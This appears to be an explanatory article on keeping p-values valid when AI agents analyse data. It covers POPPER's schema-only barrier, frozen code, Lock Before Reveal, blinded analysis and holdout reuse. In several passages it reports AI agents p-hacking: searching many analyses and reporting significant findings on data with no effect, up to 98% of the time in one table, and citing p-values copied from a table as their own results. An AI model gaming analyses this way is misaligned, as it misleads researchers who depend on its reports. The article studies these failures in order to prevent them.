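The definition of "close" is fairly generous, since if the reference p-value is 0.03, anything from about 0.008 to 0.05 counts. The best score on the hard tasks was 33.0%, from a small model the researchers had trained for this purpose. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, so current models probably do better.

A p-value that differs from the reference isn't necessarily invalid, because some questions have more than one defensible analysis. The hard tasks also include datasets that the researchers deliberately damaged, for example with extreme values. So these scores don't give a false-positive rate for POPPER, but they show that its assumption of valid p-values is hard to meet.

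The remaining errors came from analytical choices rather than arithmetic. The smaller of the two specially trained models failed 213 tasks in one set of attempts, mostly because it specified the wrong statistical model or mishandled damaged data. The researchers found no case where it chose the right sample, statistical model and other details but still computed the wrong p-value. Bertran and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They gave agents one human team's documented specification for the football data, and although the agents could deviate from it, their estimates clustered around the team's original estimate. A sufficiently detailed plan can therefore remove much of the variation.

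### Freezing the code

The most detailed plan is the analysis program itself. Freezing the whole program before it runs on the real data settles every choice that a verbal description leaves open, and the argument for a single test applies again. The program can still respond to the data, for instance by dropping impossible ages, as long as the rule is already in the code and the p-value accounts for it.

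Researchers can enforce the freeze with a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone edits the file. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a stock-market study, recorded a hash of its plan, settings and analysis code. A lock on the 2026 prices checked the hash before opening, and the system logged every read. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) used code that ran the main study only if the plan was frozen and its hash matched.

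A matching hash proves only that the files haven't changed since someone recorded the hash. The plans for *Platonic Representations* stayed on a local machine, so outsiders have to trust the date, which is why the paper doesn't call the plans preregistered. The study's pilot on separate data was useful because it led to the removal of a statistically wrong rule for choosing video clips, which the frozen code would otherwise have applied to the main study.

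OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on patient records in England, works in a similar way on a large scale. Its main purpose is privacy. Researchers never need direct access to the records because they develop their code on dummy data that imitate the format of the real data. According to the Bennett Institute (2025), the Oxford group behind the platform, researchers must put their code on the public site GitHub before submitting it. OpenSAFELY runs the code automatically inside a secure environment and returns summary results. A public dashboard lists each job, what it did, who requested it and when.

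The Bennett Institute's *how opensafely makes reproducible research easier* (2024) suggests that this log discourages data dredging, another name for snooping. It probably does, but it doesn't prevent snooping, because the code is frozen only for each run, not for the whole project. Researchers can look at the summary results, change the code and submit it again.

Readers can at least see the earlier runs. If the log shows four versions of a test, they might require a p-value below 0.05 / 4. That correction isn't enough if the results of one version shaped the next. For a valid p-value, the library would need to fix in advance which run counts and make sure that nobody has seen relevant results before that run.

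### What if the real data differ from the dummy data?

OpenSAFELY's *Supplying a dummy dataset* requires dummy data to be randomly generated but similar enough to the real data for the code to run. In one OpenSAFELY exercise, users confirm that every event in the dummy data falls between a patient's birth and death. Real records are messier, so code tested only on such dates may fail on one that contains a mistyped date.

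A crash is the easier problem because everyone notices it. In POPPER's GRAP2 run, Huang and colleagues had o1 write each analysis in one go, without exploring the table first, because of limits on how often they could call it. The code for the second test then crashed on duplicate entries. Fixing it means choosing whether to average the duplicates, keep the first or drop them all, which is a new analysis choice made after the code has touched the real data.

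Error logs can also carry data back to the researcher. OpenSAFELY shows users the last 10 kilobytes of each log from a real run so that they can diagnose errors, and acknowledges that the logs might occasionally include a few rows of data. Those rows would hardly help anyone snoop when the dataset covers millions of patients, but they could when it covers only the library's 200 borrowers.

Silent failures are worse. Suppose the library records an unreturned book as 999 days late, but the dummy data have no such code. The program runs without an error, and a few lost books dominate the average. Or suppose families borrow and return books together, while the dummy borrowers act independently. The program may then treat 200 borrowers as 200 independent observations and report a p-value that is too small.

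For a randomised trial, the library can avoid most of these problems by using its real table with the reminder labels shuffled. Shuffling removes the effect of reminders but keeps the unreturned books, duplicates and typing errors. If the library assigned reminders by family, it should shuffle them by family too. The programmer can debug freely on this version, as long as the real labels stay hidden. For data without random assignment, the shuffled table is less like the real one because shuffling also destroys real relationships between the columns.

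Running the frozen program on many shuffled tables is also a good way to test it. About 5% of the tables should give a p-value of 0.05 or less. If the program runs four independent tests and reports only the smallest p-value, about 19% will.

POPPER could adopt most of this. The execution agent would write its program from the schema and some made-up rows, and ordinary software would run it once on the real data and return only a p-value or a notice that the program failed. The agent couldn't adapt to surprises in the data, which would somewhat reduce the test's statistical power. It could partly compensate by choosing methods that tolerate outliers from the start. Seeing the data didn't help in the P-Bench example where GPT-5.4 detected outliers but still used linear regression.

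Freezing the code would not have prevented the RAB39A error, because frozen code can still address the wrong question. But someone could have compared the program with the proposal before it ran, without seeing any results, and noticed that the analysis included no trait related to IL-2.

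## Do barriers lower false positives in experiments?

Committing to an analysis before seeing the results lowers false positives, but no published experiment seems to test POPPER's kind of barrier by itself. Huang and colleagues never ran POPPER without its barrier. The closest direct test used randomised experiments in which the treatment had no effect. Language models reported false positives 11.1% of the time when they could search the results, and 6.8% when they had to fix each analysis in advance.

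### POPPER's benchmark

Huang and colleagues measured false positives by testing hypotheses they knew to be false. They made these by shuffling the columns of each dataset, which leaves only chance relationships between them. They used equal numbers of true and false hypotheses for DiscoveryBench, and 20 true and 50 false ones for the biology collection. They ran everything five times with a 10% limit on false positives, and allowed at most three tests per hypothesis for DiscoveryBench and five for the biology collection.

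The main model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024, so the numbers say little about what current models would achieve. The comparisons between versions are more useful. Each cell gives the results for DiscoveryBench, IL-2 and interferon-gamma, in that order:

| System | False positives | Power |
|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3%, 8.2%, 8.5% | 63.8%, 58.0%, 59.1% |
| POPPER without the relevance checker | 13.4%, 34.0%, 30.0% | 61.0%, 89.7%, 71.7% |
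| POPPER with Fisher's combined test instead of e-values | 31.1%, 26.4%, 17.3% | 74.1%, 80.0%, 65.0% |
| POPPER with analysis code written directly | 14.0%, 10.5%, 9.0% | 54.4%, 52.6%, 45.0% |
| ReAct, a single agent with the data | 7.8%, 0%, 0% | 38.3%, 1.0%, 2.0% |

POPPER's false-positive rates are all close to the 10% limit. The 10.3% rate is slightly above the limit, but by much less than it varied between runs.

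These rates are roughly five to ten times the 1.0% to 1.8% expected if every assumption held, so at least one assumption was probably failing regularly. Reused data could account for the biology results, because repeating one test five times would still keep the rate within the 10% limit. But repetition alone doesn't explain the 10.3% on DiscoveryBench, where at most three tests were allowed. Invalid p-values probably contributed there.

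### Why doesn't this test the barrier?

No version of POPPER in the benchmark gave the design agent the data, so we can't tell whether the barrier prevented any false positives, or how many.

ReAct comes closest to a comparison without a barrier, because it is a single agent that alternates between reasoning and running code on the full data. It had fewer false positives than POPPER, but this doesn't show that access to the data is harmless, because ReAct also validated only 1% to 2% of the true biology hypotheses. An agent that validates almost nothing will have few false positives whether or not it snoops. ReAct also lacks POPPER's relevance checker, repeated tests and e-values, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access. At most, the result suggests that this model didn't search aggressively for significant results when the user supplied the hypothesis and nobody pressed it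 to find something.

Even with the barrier unchanged and the design agent seeing only schemas, other changes to the system greatly increased false positives. Removing the relevance checker raised the false-positive rate on the IL-2 hypotheses from 8.2% to 34.0%. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku raised it to 78.0%. Haiku also validated 83.5% of the true IL-2 hypotheses, so its verdicts barely distinguished true hypotheses from false ones.

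One comparison does change how closely an agent looks at the data, but the agent is the one that executes the tests. In the "written directly" version, it generates its analysis code instead of exploring the tables step by step. Power was lower and false positives were slightly higher on all three sets, though the differences in false positives on the biology sets were well within the variation between runs. Still, the results suggest a risk in freezing code early, since an agent that explores less may write worse tests. Current models would probably lose less from this than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

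Huang and colleagues also compared POPPER with nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians, who had the full data and could have snooped. They found no significant difference in false positives or power. However, the comparison included only nine false hypotheses, and even zero false positives among nine would be compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 28%.

### What shuffled data can't show

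Shuffling removes from the data any results that a model remembers from training, so this benchmark can't detect that kind of leakage. Reversing the patterns in a dataset is more informative. *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (2026) describes a benchmark that alters the dates, coordinates and species information in nature observations so that the opposite of each real pattern holds. A system that relied on memory would wrongly report that fungi peak in autumn. This checks whether a conclusion comes from the data, but not whether a remembered result influenced the choice of test, which is the concern with a design agent.

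Shuffled data are also too easy a test, because shuffling removes the misleading correlations that the real GTEx table can contain between genes that don't regulate each other. A harder benchmark would leave the tables intact and use genes that the laboratory experiment found to have no effect on IL-2. POPPER's false-positive rate on those genes could well be higher than 8.2%.

Removing the relevance checker did a lot of damage, which may seem odd, since irrelevant tests shouldn't find relationships in shuffled data either. Huang and colleagues attribute the damage to irrelevant and misleading tests but don't explain how such tests reach significance after shuffling. It may happen because shuffling changes the order of a column but not its values. If a table lists only genetic variants with strong effects, all its p-values are small in any order. An agent that looks up one of these p-values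 and reports it as its own result, as in the RAB39A run, will then "validate" almost any hypothesis.

### Fixing each analysis before its outcomes arrive

He, Wu and colleagues came closest to a direct test in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, from November 2026. Their agents always test whether a randomly assigned treatment changed a particular outcome, rather than choosing a hypothesis, and they search for pre-treatment records that make the estimate more precise. In the library's trial of reminders, for example, some borrowers return everything late whether or not they get one. If the agent can predict this from last year's loans, the library can adjust for it and get a less noisy estimate of the reminder's effect.

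Each method of adjustment is valid if the agent chooses it in advance. But an agent that tries ten methods and sees the estimated effect from each can report whichever looks most convincing.

The proposed rule, Lock Before Reveal, divides the experiment into batches and requires the agent to fix the analysis of each batch before seeing that batch's treatment assignments or outcomes. Suppose the library runs a larger trial with ten batches of 200 borrowers. The agent chooses its first method from the database schema alone. The library then reveals the first batch, calculates an estimate and records it permanently. The agent can use these results to choose a better method for the next batch, but it can't revise the first estimate. At the end, the library combines all ten estimates.

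This lets the agent see far more than POPPER's design agent does, including individual results and p-values, but only from earlier batches. It is a strict version of the rule that each round must use new data.

### Why does the estimate stay unbiased?

An estimate is unbiased if it equals the true effect on average over all the ways the random assignment could have gone. He and colleagues calculate a score for each person, and the average score is the estimated effect:

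score = μ₁ − μ₀ + A(Y − μ₁)/e − (1 − A)(Y − μ₀)/(1 − e).

For each borrower, μ₁ and μ₀ are the predicted days late with and without a reminder, and Y is the actual number. A is 1 if the borrower received a reminder and 0 otherwise, and e is the probability of receiving one. The first part, μ₁ − μ₀, is the predicted effect of the reminder. The rest corrects that estimate using the difference between the actual and predicted days late.

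Suppose a borrower would be 2 days late with a reminder and 4 days late without one, so the true effect is −2, and a coin toss decides whether they get it. The agent has two prediction methods, both poor:

| Method | Score if reminded | Score if not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: predicts 4 days with a reminder, 5 without | −5 | 1 | −2 |
| B: predicts 0 days in both cases | 4 | −8 | −2 |
| Whichever gives the lower score, chosen afterwards | −5 | −8 | −6.5 |

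Both methods give the correct answer on average, because the errors in the predictions cancel out across the two results of the coin toss. Better predictions reduce the noise, and a perfect method would give −2 whichever way the coin landed. But if the agent chooses between A and B after the coin toss, the errors no longer cancel, and reminders appear to work much better than they do.

The same cancellation happens in a whole batch, provided the agent's choice of method doesn't depend on the assignments or outcomes in that batch. He and colleagues prove that this makes the combined estimate unbiased however the agent searches. The proof assumes random assignment with known probabilities, but not that the agent is honest or good at statistics. Their 95% confidence intervals (ranges meant to contain the true effect in 95% of experiments) are approximate, but become more accurate as the experiment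 grows.

### Results when the treatment did nothing

To count false positives, He and colleagues took real outcomes from four databases, covering Formula 1 drivers, classified advertisements, Amazon products and beer reviewers. They assigned an imaginary treatment at random, so its true effect was zero. Eleven language models each analysed 240 of these experiments, with ten rounds to improve their method. The researchers told the models in the prompt that a product team believed the treatment worked and wanted to know whether the effect was significant.

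| How the model worked | False positives (5% expected) |
|---|---|
| Saw results from the complete experiment, then chose which analysis to report | 11.1% |
| Fixed each batch's analysis before its outcomes were available | 6.8% |
| Used only its first analysis, chosen before any results | 7.5% |

The difference was consistent across models. False positive rates ranged from 9.6% to 12.5% with open searching and from 5.4% to 7.9% under Lock Before Reveal. When the researchers ran the programs written under Lock Before Reveal on the complete data and picked the most significant result, the rate went back up to between 8.8% and 12.1%, so the drop wasn't due to the models writing safer programs under the rule.

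The first analysis is the closest match to POPPER's barrier, since the model designed it from the schema alone. But it differs from open searching in both what the model saw and how many attempts it had. An agent with one attempt can't pick the best of ten results, even if it sees all the data.

In a further check, the researchers took sequences of ten programs that two models had proposed without feedback from the outcomes, and applied them to 2,000 new random assignments with a known effect. Under Lock Before Reveal, the intervals missed the true effect 5.0% to 5.1% of the time. When a rule instead picked whichever of the same ten programs most strongly rejected the true effect, the intervals missed it 7.5% to 8.0% of the time. So hiding outcomes from the designer isn't enough to control false positives if a later step chooses among its proposals by looking at their results.

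The 11.1% false positive rate under open searching is far below the 40% that picking the best of ten independent tests would give, because all ten analyses estimate the same effect from the same outcomes and differ only in how they reduce noise. An agent that can also choose the outcome and the subgroup has many more analyses to search through. Frontier agents with that freedom have reported significant results on up to 98% of datasets that contained no effects.

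Gunsilius and colleagues report a contrast to that last figure. They took analysis programs that agents had chosen on datasets with a real effect and ran them on new datasets with none. The results were significant only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time. The agents could therefore write valid tests, and the problem was choosing and running a test on the same data. The agents had seen a dataset before writing every program, so this isn't evidence about a barrier itself.

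### Why weren't the rates 5%?

The false-positive rate under Lock Before Reveal was still 6.8%, but the excess over 5% probably isn't due to snooping, since the first analysis involved no search and had a slightly higher rate. He and colleagues don't explain the excess, but chance is a plausible reason. Their 95% interval for the rate, 5.9% to 7.8%, excludes 5%, but it treats all 2,640 results as independent. In their main study, different methods shared the same random assignments. If the eleven models did too, an assignment that happened to put the best customers in the treatment group would have produced false positives for most of them at once.

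In the extreme case, where every model makes the same errors, there are only 240 independent results. A true rate of 5% would then produce an observed rate of 7.5% or more about 6% of the time. The check with 2,000 new assignments supports this explanation, because its error rate was almost exactly 5%.

Small batches may also have contributed, because the confidence intervals are less accurate with few observations. The Formula 1 batches had 45 drivers each, while most of the other tasks had 300 units. The difference between open searching and Lock Before Reveal is more reliable than either rate alone, since any unlucky assignments would have affected both.

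### What does committing in advance cost?

A method chosen from the schema alone was less precise than one improved by feedback, but the difference was modest. He and colleagues measured precision on ten tasks with twelve models, using the width of the confidence interval compared with making no adjustment. Because width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, it can be converted into the number of extra participants that would give the same precision:

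| Method | Average relative width | Roughly equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| First program, from the schema alone | 0.888 | 27% more participants |
| Lock Before Reveal, one program at a time | 0.872 | 32% more |
| Lock Before Reveal, combining all useful programs | 0.846 | 40% more |
| Searching on three batches, estimating from the other seven | 1.035 | 7% fewer |

With only the schema, the agent narrowed intervals by about 11%, compared with 13% to 17% for the full agent, depending on the model. Knowing what the columns mean therefore provided most of the benefit. Setting aside three batches for the search was worse than making no adjustment, because the better methods didn't make up for losing 30% of the data.

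Results varied widely around these averages. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the full agent narrowed intervals by 44% for beer reviewers, but not at all when predicting event attendance or the success of clinical trial sites. Feedback helps most when past records predict the outcome well and the agent's first guess misses the best predictors.

The precision and false-positive results come from slightly different systems. The full agent learned only whether each program improved predictions on new data. In the experiments with no effect, the agent kept one program at a time but also saw estimates and p-values, which gave it more opportunity to snoop. This makes the 6.8% false-positive rate more impressive, but the most comparable precision figure is 0.872, for one program.

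The library could apply the rule to a finished trial by keeping the results sealed and releasing them in batches. It would need earlier randomised data, such as a pilot, to fit the first prediction model. The proof doesn't apply to a database like GTEx, where nobody randomly assigned how active each gene was. POPPER's agents also choose what to test, whereas Lock Before Reveal has been tried only with a fixed question.

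### The missing experiment

Several studies from 2026 vary what an agent receives, but they either leave the designer's access to the test data unchanged or don't count false positives. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) removes the descriptions of a database and hints about its errors but lets the agent keep the data, which is nearly the reverse of a barrier. It measures accuracy rather than false positives. In one case, a hint about a problem that didn't affect the question led an agent to abandon a correct answer, so metadata can also mislead an agent.

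*A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) compares agents given different amounts of guidance, including one given only a prompt and the data. The researchers disguised a well-known dataset so agents couldn't recite its published answer of $1,794, then shifted the true effect. The agent's estimates mostly followed the shift, which is good evidence that it used the data. But the comparison between levels of guidance measures only how far estimates were from the truth, so it can't be used to tell how often the agent found effects that didn't exist.

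A direct experiment would vary only what the design agent can see, keeping the model, instructions and number of attempts the same. The data could come from the library's trial. Researchers would reshuffle the reminder labels to create many datasets with no effect, leaving the other columns unchanged. Gunsilius and colleagues did this with data from two published randomised trials. This method avoids the unrealistic tables that come from shuffling every column.

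The design agent would then work under one of four conditions:

| What the design agent sees | What it could learn |
|---|---|
| A schema written before the trial | Which tests are possible |
| The schema and a decoy table, with the labels shuffled again | What the data look like, but nothing about the result |
| The schema and the average lateness in each group | Which way the result leans |
| The schema and the table used for the test | The result of any test it tries |

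The decoy table matters because seeing data also helps a designer in legitimate ways, such as showing which subgroups are large enough to test and how the library records missing books. If agents with the decoy had as few false positives as those with the schema, but more power, the best barrier would hide only the labels. If agents with the real table also had a false positive rate near 5%, they wouldn't be exploiting what they saw, and the barrier would be unnecessary for those agents and that task.

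The design agent should submit a frozen program in every condition, so that no execution agent can add false positives. Schema-only agents have no opportunity to snoop, so if their false positive rate were well above 5%, their programs would be producing invalid p-values.

About 580 datasets per condition would give a 90% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 5% and 10%. Detecting a difference between 5% and 7.5% would take about 2,000. At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid, four conditions with 580 datasets each would cost only about $3,900. The experiment would also need datasets with real effects of known size to measure power. *Searching for What Matters* uses planted hypotheses in this way to count the ones an agent misses.

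Renaming columns could help show whether a model's memory affects its proposals. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) gave an agent real and shuffled versions of 11 datasets, sometimes replacing the column names with labels such as feature1. They treated this change as harmless to an agent that had the data, but an agent that sees only the schema needs to know what the columns contain. *Epistemic Blinding* (2026) suggests replacing only the names of particular entities, such as genes, so the agent would still know that a column contains gene activity.

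Access to the data might also matter less than expected if agents don't use it. In *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection*, the system had the data, but a growing share of its proposals came from the model's general knowledge over successive rounds. Researchers testing barriers should therefore record what the agent looked at before each proposal.

A quicker option is to use POPPER's existing benchmark and add one condition in which the design agent has the same coding environment as the execution agent. The benchmark's 50 false biology hypotheses would be enough to detect heavy snooping, such as picking the best of 20 tests in every round, but not a rise in the false positive rate from 8% to 12%.

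## What has to be hidden, and what else protects a test?

Showing a design agent only the schema hides more than a valid test requires. Only the part of the data that varies by chance under the null hypothesis has to stay hidden. In the library's trial, that is the column recording who got a reminder. The designer could study all 200 borrowers' days late without the group labels, and then choose a test.

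### Choosing a test from pooled outcomes

Call the pooled outcomes y, and suppose the designer picks a shuffling test s after studying them. If reminders do nothing, the labels are independent of y, so for any y

P(p_s ≤ α | y) ≤ α.

This is true of every test on the designer's list, including the one the designer picked based on y. The rest of the one-test argument then applies as before, except that the choice only has to be independent of the labels.

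Posch and Proschan (2012), in *Unplanned adaptations before breaking the blind*, apply this to clinical trials in which something goes wrong before anyone has seen the results by group. Their example is a trial of diets for high blood pressure. Suppose the main outcome had been a rise of at least 10 points, and too few people in the whole trial had one for any result to reach significance. The investigators could have switched to a rise of 5 points without raising the false-positive rate. If the pooled data contained outliers, they could have switched to a test based on ranks.

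The library could run into the same problem. Suppose it planned to count only books more than 30 days overdue, and the pooled data show four borrowers with such books. Even if all four were in the group without reminders, the p-value would be about 0.12, so the test couldn't give a significant result. A designer who saw the pooled column would lower the 30-day cutoff, while one who saw only the schema would run the test without knowing this.

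*Clinical trials impacted by the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) cites European and American guidance that is less concerned about false positives when changes to a trial are based on pooled data. It notes that these changes can include the statistical model or the test itself. The sample size can change too. If the library had paired its borrowers and reminded one of each pair, it could have counted the pairs in which exactly one person was late and recruited more pairs if there were too few. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) shows that the usual test for such pairs stays valid, because if reminders have no effect, either borrower is still equally likely to be the late one.

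Hiding group labels seems to reduce power only slightly, if at all. *Adaptive clinical trial designs with blinded selection of binary composite endpoints* (2022) simulated trials in which the main outcome was chosen partway through. Choosing from pooled data controlled the false-positive rate, while choosing from data with group labels inflated it. Power with the labels was equal or only slightly higher.

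The library should commit to a shuffling test before anyone looks at the pooled data. Otherwise the designer could use the pooled outcomes to work out whether the planned test or the shuffling test is more likely to reject, and keep that one. Posch and Proschan consider this a tiny problem in large trials, where the two tests are nearly identical. *Some Notes on Blinded Sample Size Re-Estimation* (2013) points out that shuffling also has a drawback in small trials, where it can produce only a limited set of p-values and so loses power. With three borrowers in each group, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so a one-sided p-value can't go below 0.05.

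A similar approach could work for some tests on existing databases. A test of whether GRAP2's activity correlates with IL-2's depends on which values come from the same tissue. If each gene's values were shuffled separately, the designer could see outliers and missing entries without seeing which values belong together. But the shuffling test also assumes the tissues are interchangeable, which is doubtful for GTEx's related tissues.

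### When pooled data give the result away

Posch and Proschan describe an unscrupulous investigator who looks at three pooled outcomes in an AIDS trial: deaths, serious illness and the level of the experimental drug in each patient's blood. The drug level reveals who got the treatment, so the investigator can pick whichever of the other two outcomes favours it. In the library's table, a column called messages_delivered would also reveal who got the treatment.

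The shuffling test is still a valid test of the hypothesis that the treatment affects nothing the investigator looked at. But everyone already knows that taking a drug changes the amount of it in the blood, so rejecting that hypothesis is useless. The investigator wants to conclude that the drug prevents deaths, and the test doesn't support that conclusion.

Showing summaries instead of rows doesn't reliably prevent data snooping. The correlation between drug level and deaths doesn't identify any patient, but comparing it with the correlation between drug level and illness shows which outcome has the stronger result. Missing data can also leak information if one group drops out more often, and so can the share of patients who stick to their treatment.

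Group sizes can matter if the designer looks partway through. In Posch and Proschan's deliberately tiny example, a trial will have three treated patients and three controls. Suppose the first three patients have all had heart attacks. If the designer knows that these were the three controls, it knows that the planned test will be significant if no treated patient has one. It can then keep the plan, and enlarge the trial in less promising cases. The remedy is to shuffle labels among the patients before the look and, separately, among those after it.

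The metadata check suggested earlier, shuffling the reminder column to see what changes, would miss messages_delivered because that column stays the same when the labels move. Someone has to read the list of columns and judge which ones, apart from the outcome under test, a reminder could affect. Even when the p-value is valid, the estimated effect can be biased, because nobody can say how the designer would have reacted to other pooled data.

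### Hiding one bit of each p-value

*AdaPT* (Lei and Fithian, 2016) hides even less. It tests many hypotheses at once, such as whether reminders work at each of 1,000 libraries that have all run the trial. For each library, the analyst sees the pair {p, 1 − p}, so a p-value of 0.01 looks the same as one of 0.99. The only missing bit is which of the two numbers is the real p-value. If reminders do nothing at that library, each number is equally likely to be the real one.

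The analyst also sees side information, such as each library's size and location, and proposes a cut-off that can vary with it. R is the number of p-values at or below the cut-off, and A is the number in the mirror-image region near 1. True null hypotheses fall in both regions equally often, so A estimates how many of the R results are false. The estimated share of false discoveries is

(1 + A) / R.

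If this estimate is above the target, the analyst has to lower the cut-off somewhere, which reveals the p-values that no longer qualify, and then try again. In Lei and Fithian's illustration, A is 4 and R is 11, so the estimate is 45% and the analyst has to continue. For the libraries, the analyst might notice that the masked pairs are more extreme in towns, and so keep the cut-off high there and lower it for villages. The analyst can use any method to choose where to lower it, including a hunch, and the false discovery rate stays under control.

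Side information can greatly increase power. Lei and Fithian cite a study of a breast cancer drug that tested 22,283 genes. Methods that used a ranking of the genes based on data from higher doses found hundreds of differences, while the standard method, which ignores the ranking, found none.

The assumptions are demanding, though. The p-values of true null hypotheses have to be independent, which rules out GRAP2's four tests of one correlation, and small ones can be no more common than their mirror images, which isn't true of some valid tests. Because of the 1 in the formula, a target of 10% requires at least ten discoveries. *AdaPT-GMM* (2021) uses a more general mask to ease some of the method's shortcomings. Masking suits a screen of thousands of genes much better than POPPER's three to five tests.

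### Blind analysis in particle physics

When physicists search for a particle, they often hide the signal region, the range of measurements where the particle would show up. They settle the analysis using simulations and real data from outside that range, then reveal ("unblind") the hidden data.

In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work this way on archived data, including in a search for Higgs bosons decaying into pairs of tau particles at the Large Hadron Collider. The agents first defined the signal region and planned the analysis. They then tested their statistical model on artificial data that matched the expected background, sometimes adding a known signal to check that the model could recover it.

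Next, the agents analyse a random 10% of the real data in the signal region to catch problems such as a model that doesn't fit. The system then stops and gives a person the draft results and a checklist. That person can approve the full analysis, request changes or halt it.

The blind is an instruction to the agents to "never access signal region data until explicitly told unblinding is approved". This is weaker than POPPER's barrier, because POPPER's design agent has no tool for opening the tables. Locking the signal-region data in a separate file until approval would fix this weakness.

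The 10% sample also leaks a little information if it leads to changes and is then included in the final result. If someone picks whichever of two independent one-sided tests looks better in the sample, and there is no real effect, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 7%. Picking on all the data would raise it to 9.75%. Leaving the sample out of the final test would remove the leak but leave only 90% of the data for that test.

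Blinding doesn't hide results that the model remembers from training, and most of these analyses repeated published measurements. *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes an agent that repeated a published collider study and was told not to tune its work to the published numbers. GPT-5 has done poorly at ignoring what it knows, which is a reason to doubt that such instructions work. Moreno and colleagues also ran single demonstrations and didn't measure false positives, so their work shows that agents can follow a blinded procedure from start to finish, but not how much protection the procedure gives.

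Physicists who are measuring a quantity, rather than searching for a particle, can use a hidden offset instead. Software adds a secret constant to every estimate until the analysis is final. If the library did this, the designer might see an estimate that reminders change lateness by "6.1 days". The designer could then check whether the number is stable across branches without knowing whether the true figure is positive or negative.

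A secret offset keeps analysts from steering towards an expected value, but it does little against an agent searching for the largest possible effect. If one analysis gives 6.1 days and another gives 5.8, the second is 0.3 days lower whatever the offset is, and an agent looking for a reduction will choose it. Giving each analysis its own secret offset would prevent this comparison, but the designer could then no longer check whether the analyses agree.

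### What does hiding too much cost?

A schema-only designer can propose tests that have no chance of succeeding, and it also can't check the assumptions behind a test. Posch and Proschan mention a trial for Pompe disease, a rare muscle disorder, that changed its main analysis after the investigators found that the data violated the original model's assumptions. The designer can also lose statistical power by picking an outcome that turns out to be rare, which is why investigators in a heart trial broadened their main outcome.

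Errors in the data are harder to handle, because nobody knows in advance what to look for. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration study by Miao and colleagues, they found that the data file distributed with it assigned respondents to the wrong countries, and that some outcome columns contained answers to other survey questions. They suspect that only the distributed copy was wrong, and their results were similar after they corrected it. But the column names looked normal, so a designer who saw only the schema couldn't have noticed the errors.

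Pooled outcomes would solve many of these problems for a randomised trial. For other data, someone other than the designer has to look for errors.

### Splitting the data

The most familiar protection that lets an agent explore freely is to split the data at random. The agent explores one part, chooses a test and runs it once on the other part. The choice of test is then independent of the data it runs on, provided that the rows are independent of each other and the agent had not seen the second part when it chose the test.

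Setting aside data for exploration reduces the power of the final test. If reminders cut late returns from 30% to 20%, a trial with 800 borrowers would detect the effect about nine times in ten, but less than two times in three if half the borrowers were set aside. For the library's actual 200 borrowers, the chance would fall from about one in three to one in five. Exploration can recover some of the lost power by finding a better test, but small datasets rarely have enough rows for both exploration and testing. Lock Before Reveal reduces this loss in randomised experiments.

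Splitting also depends on using the second part only once. An agent that gets a disappointing result, goes back to exploring and tries again is snooping on the second part too.

### A holdout that survives reuse

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* describes a way to use the second part, the holdout, many times. The agent can explore the first part freely but can query the holdout only through a program called Thresholdout. Each query must be about an average, such as how often a rule predicts lateness correctly.

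Thresholdout computes the answer on both parts of the data. If the two answers are close, it returns the one from the first part, so the agent learns only that its result held up. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout's answer with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget is gone, it stops answering. An agent whose results usually hold up can therefore ask a great many questions.

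The experiment used pure noise, with 10,000 random columns and a random yes/no label. There were 10,000 records for exploration and another 10,000 in the holdout. The simulated analyst kept columns that seemed to predict the label in both parts and combined the best 500 into one rule. The rule appeared more than 63% accurate on both parts, although no rule could truly beat 50%. When the analyst queried the holdout through Thresholdout, it no longer overfitted the holdout, and the reported accuracy was right to within the threshold of 4 percentage points. In a second experiment, where 20 columns contained a real signal, the analyst still found a good rule using Thresholdout.

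The experiment used much looser settings than the proof requires. If an agent wants 100 answers that are all accurate to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, and fewer than ten of its questions overfit, the proof's formula requires about 14 million records in the holdout. The method can evidently work with far fewer, but the library's 200 borrowers are far too few. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also objects that the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size, and proposes an alternative for a wider class of hypotheses.

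A simpler version would suit a system like POPPER better. Suppose the design agent can propose up to 20 tests, is told only whether each one is significant, and stops at the first yes. As long as it continues, every answer has been no, so the data can't influence which test comes next. The 20 tests are effectively fixed in advance, even if they all use the same rows. A cut-off of 0.05 / 20, or 0.0025, then keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. This wouldn't work if the agent saw the p-values, because it could follow up whichever was closest to the cut-off.

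### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues hide nothing from the agent and correct its p-value afterwards. The need for a correction is clear from their simulations of an employment programme that had no effect on anything. They asked four frontier agents for "one compelling, defensible finding", and this is how often each reported a significant result:

| Agent | Significant results with no real effects |
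|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

The method exploits the fact that an agent, unlike a human analyst, can start again with no memory of the first attempt. Suppose the agent reported analysis q with a p-value of u. The correction multiplies u by

λ = P(agent picks q | q's p-value is at most u) / P(agent picks q).

If the agent picks q equally often whatever the result, λ is 1 and the p-value stays the same. If it favours q when the result looks good, λ is above 1. In the minimum-wage example, the agent reports whichever of two p-values is smaller. It picks the teenage test half the time overall, but 97.5% of the time when that test's p-value is 0.05 or less. So λ is 1.95, and a p-value of 0.05 becomes 0.0975, which is the actual false-positive rate.

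To estimate λ, the researchers draw many random subsamples of the data and run the agent's finished code on each. They use the results to sort the subsamples by whether q looks at least as good as it originally did. They then run a fresh copy of the agent on subsamples of both kinds and count how often it picks q again.

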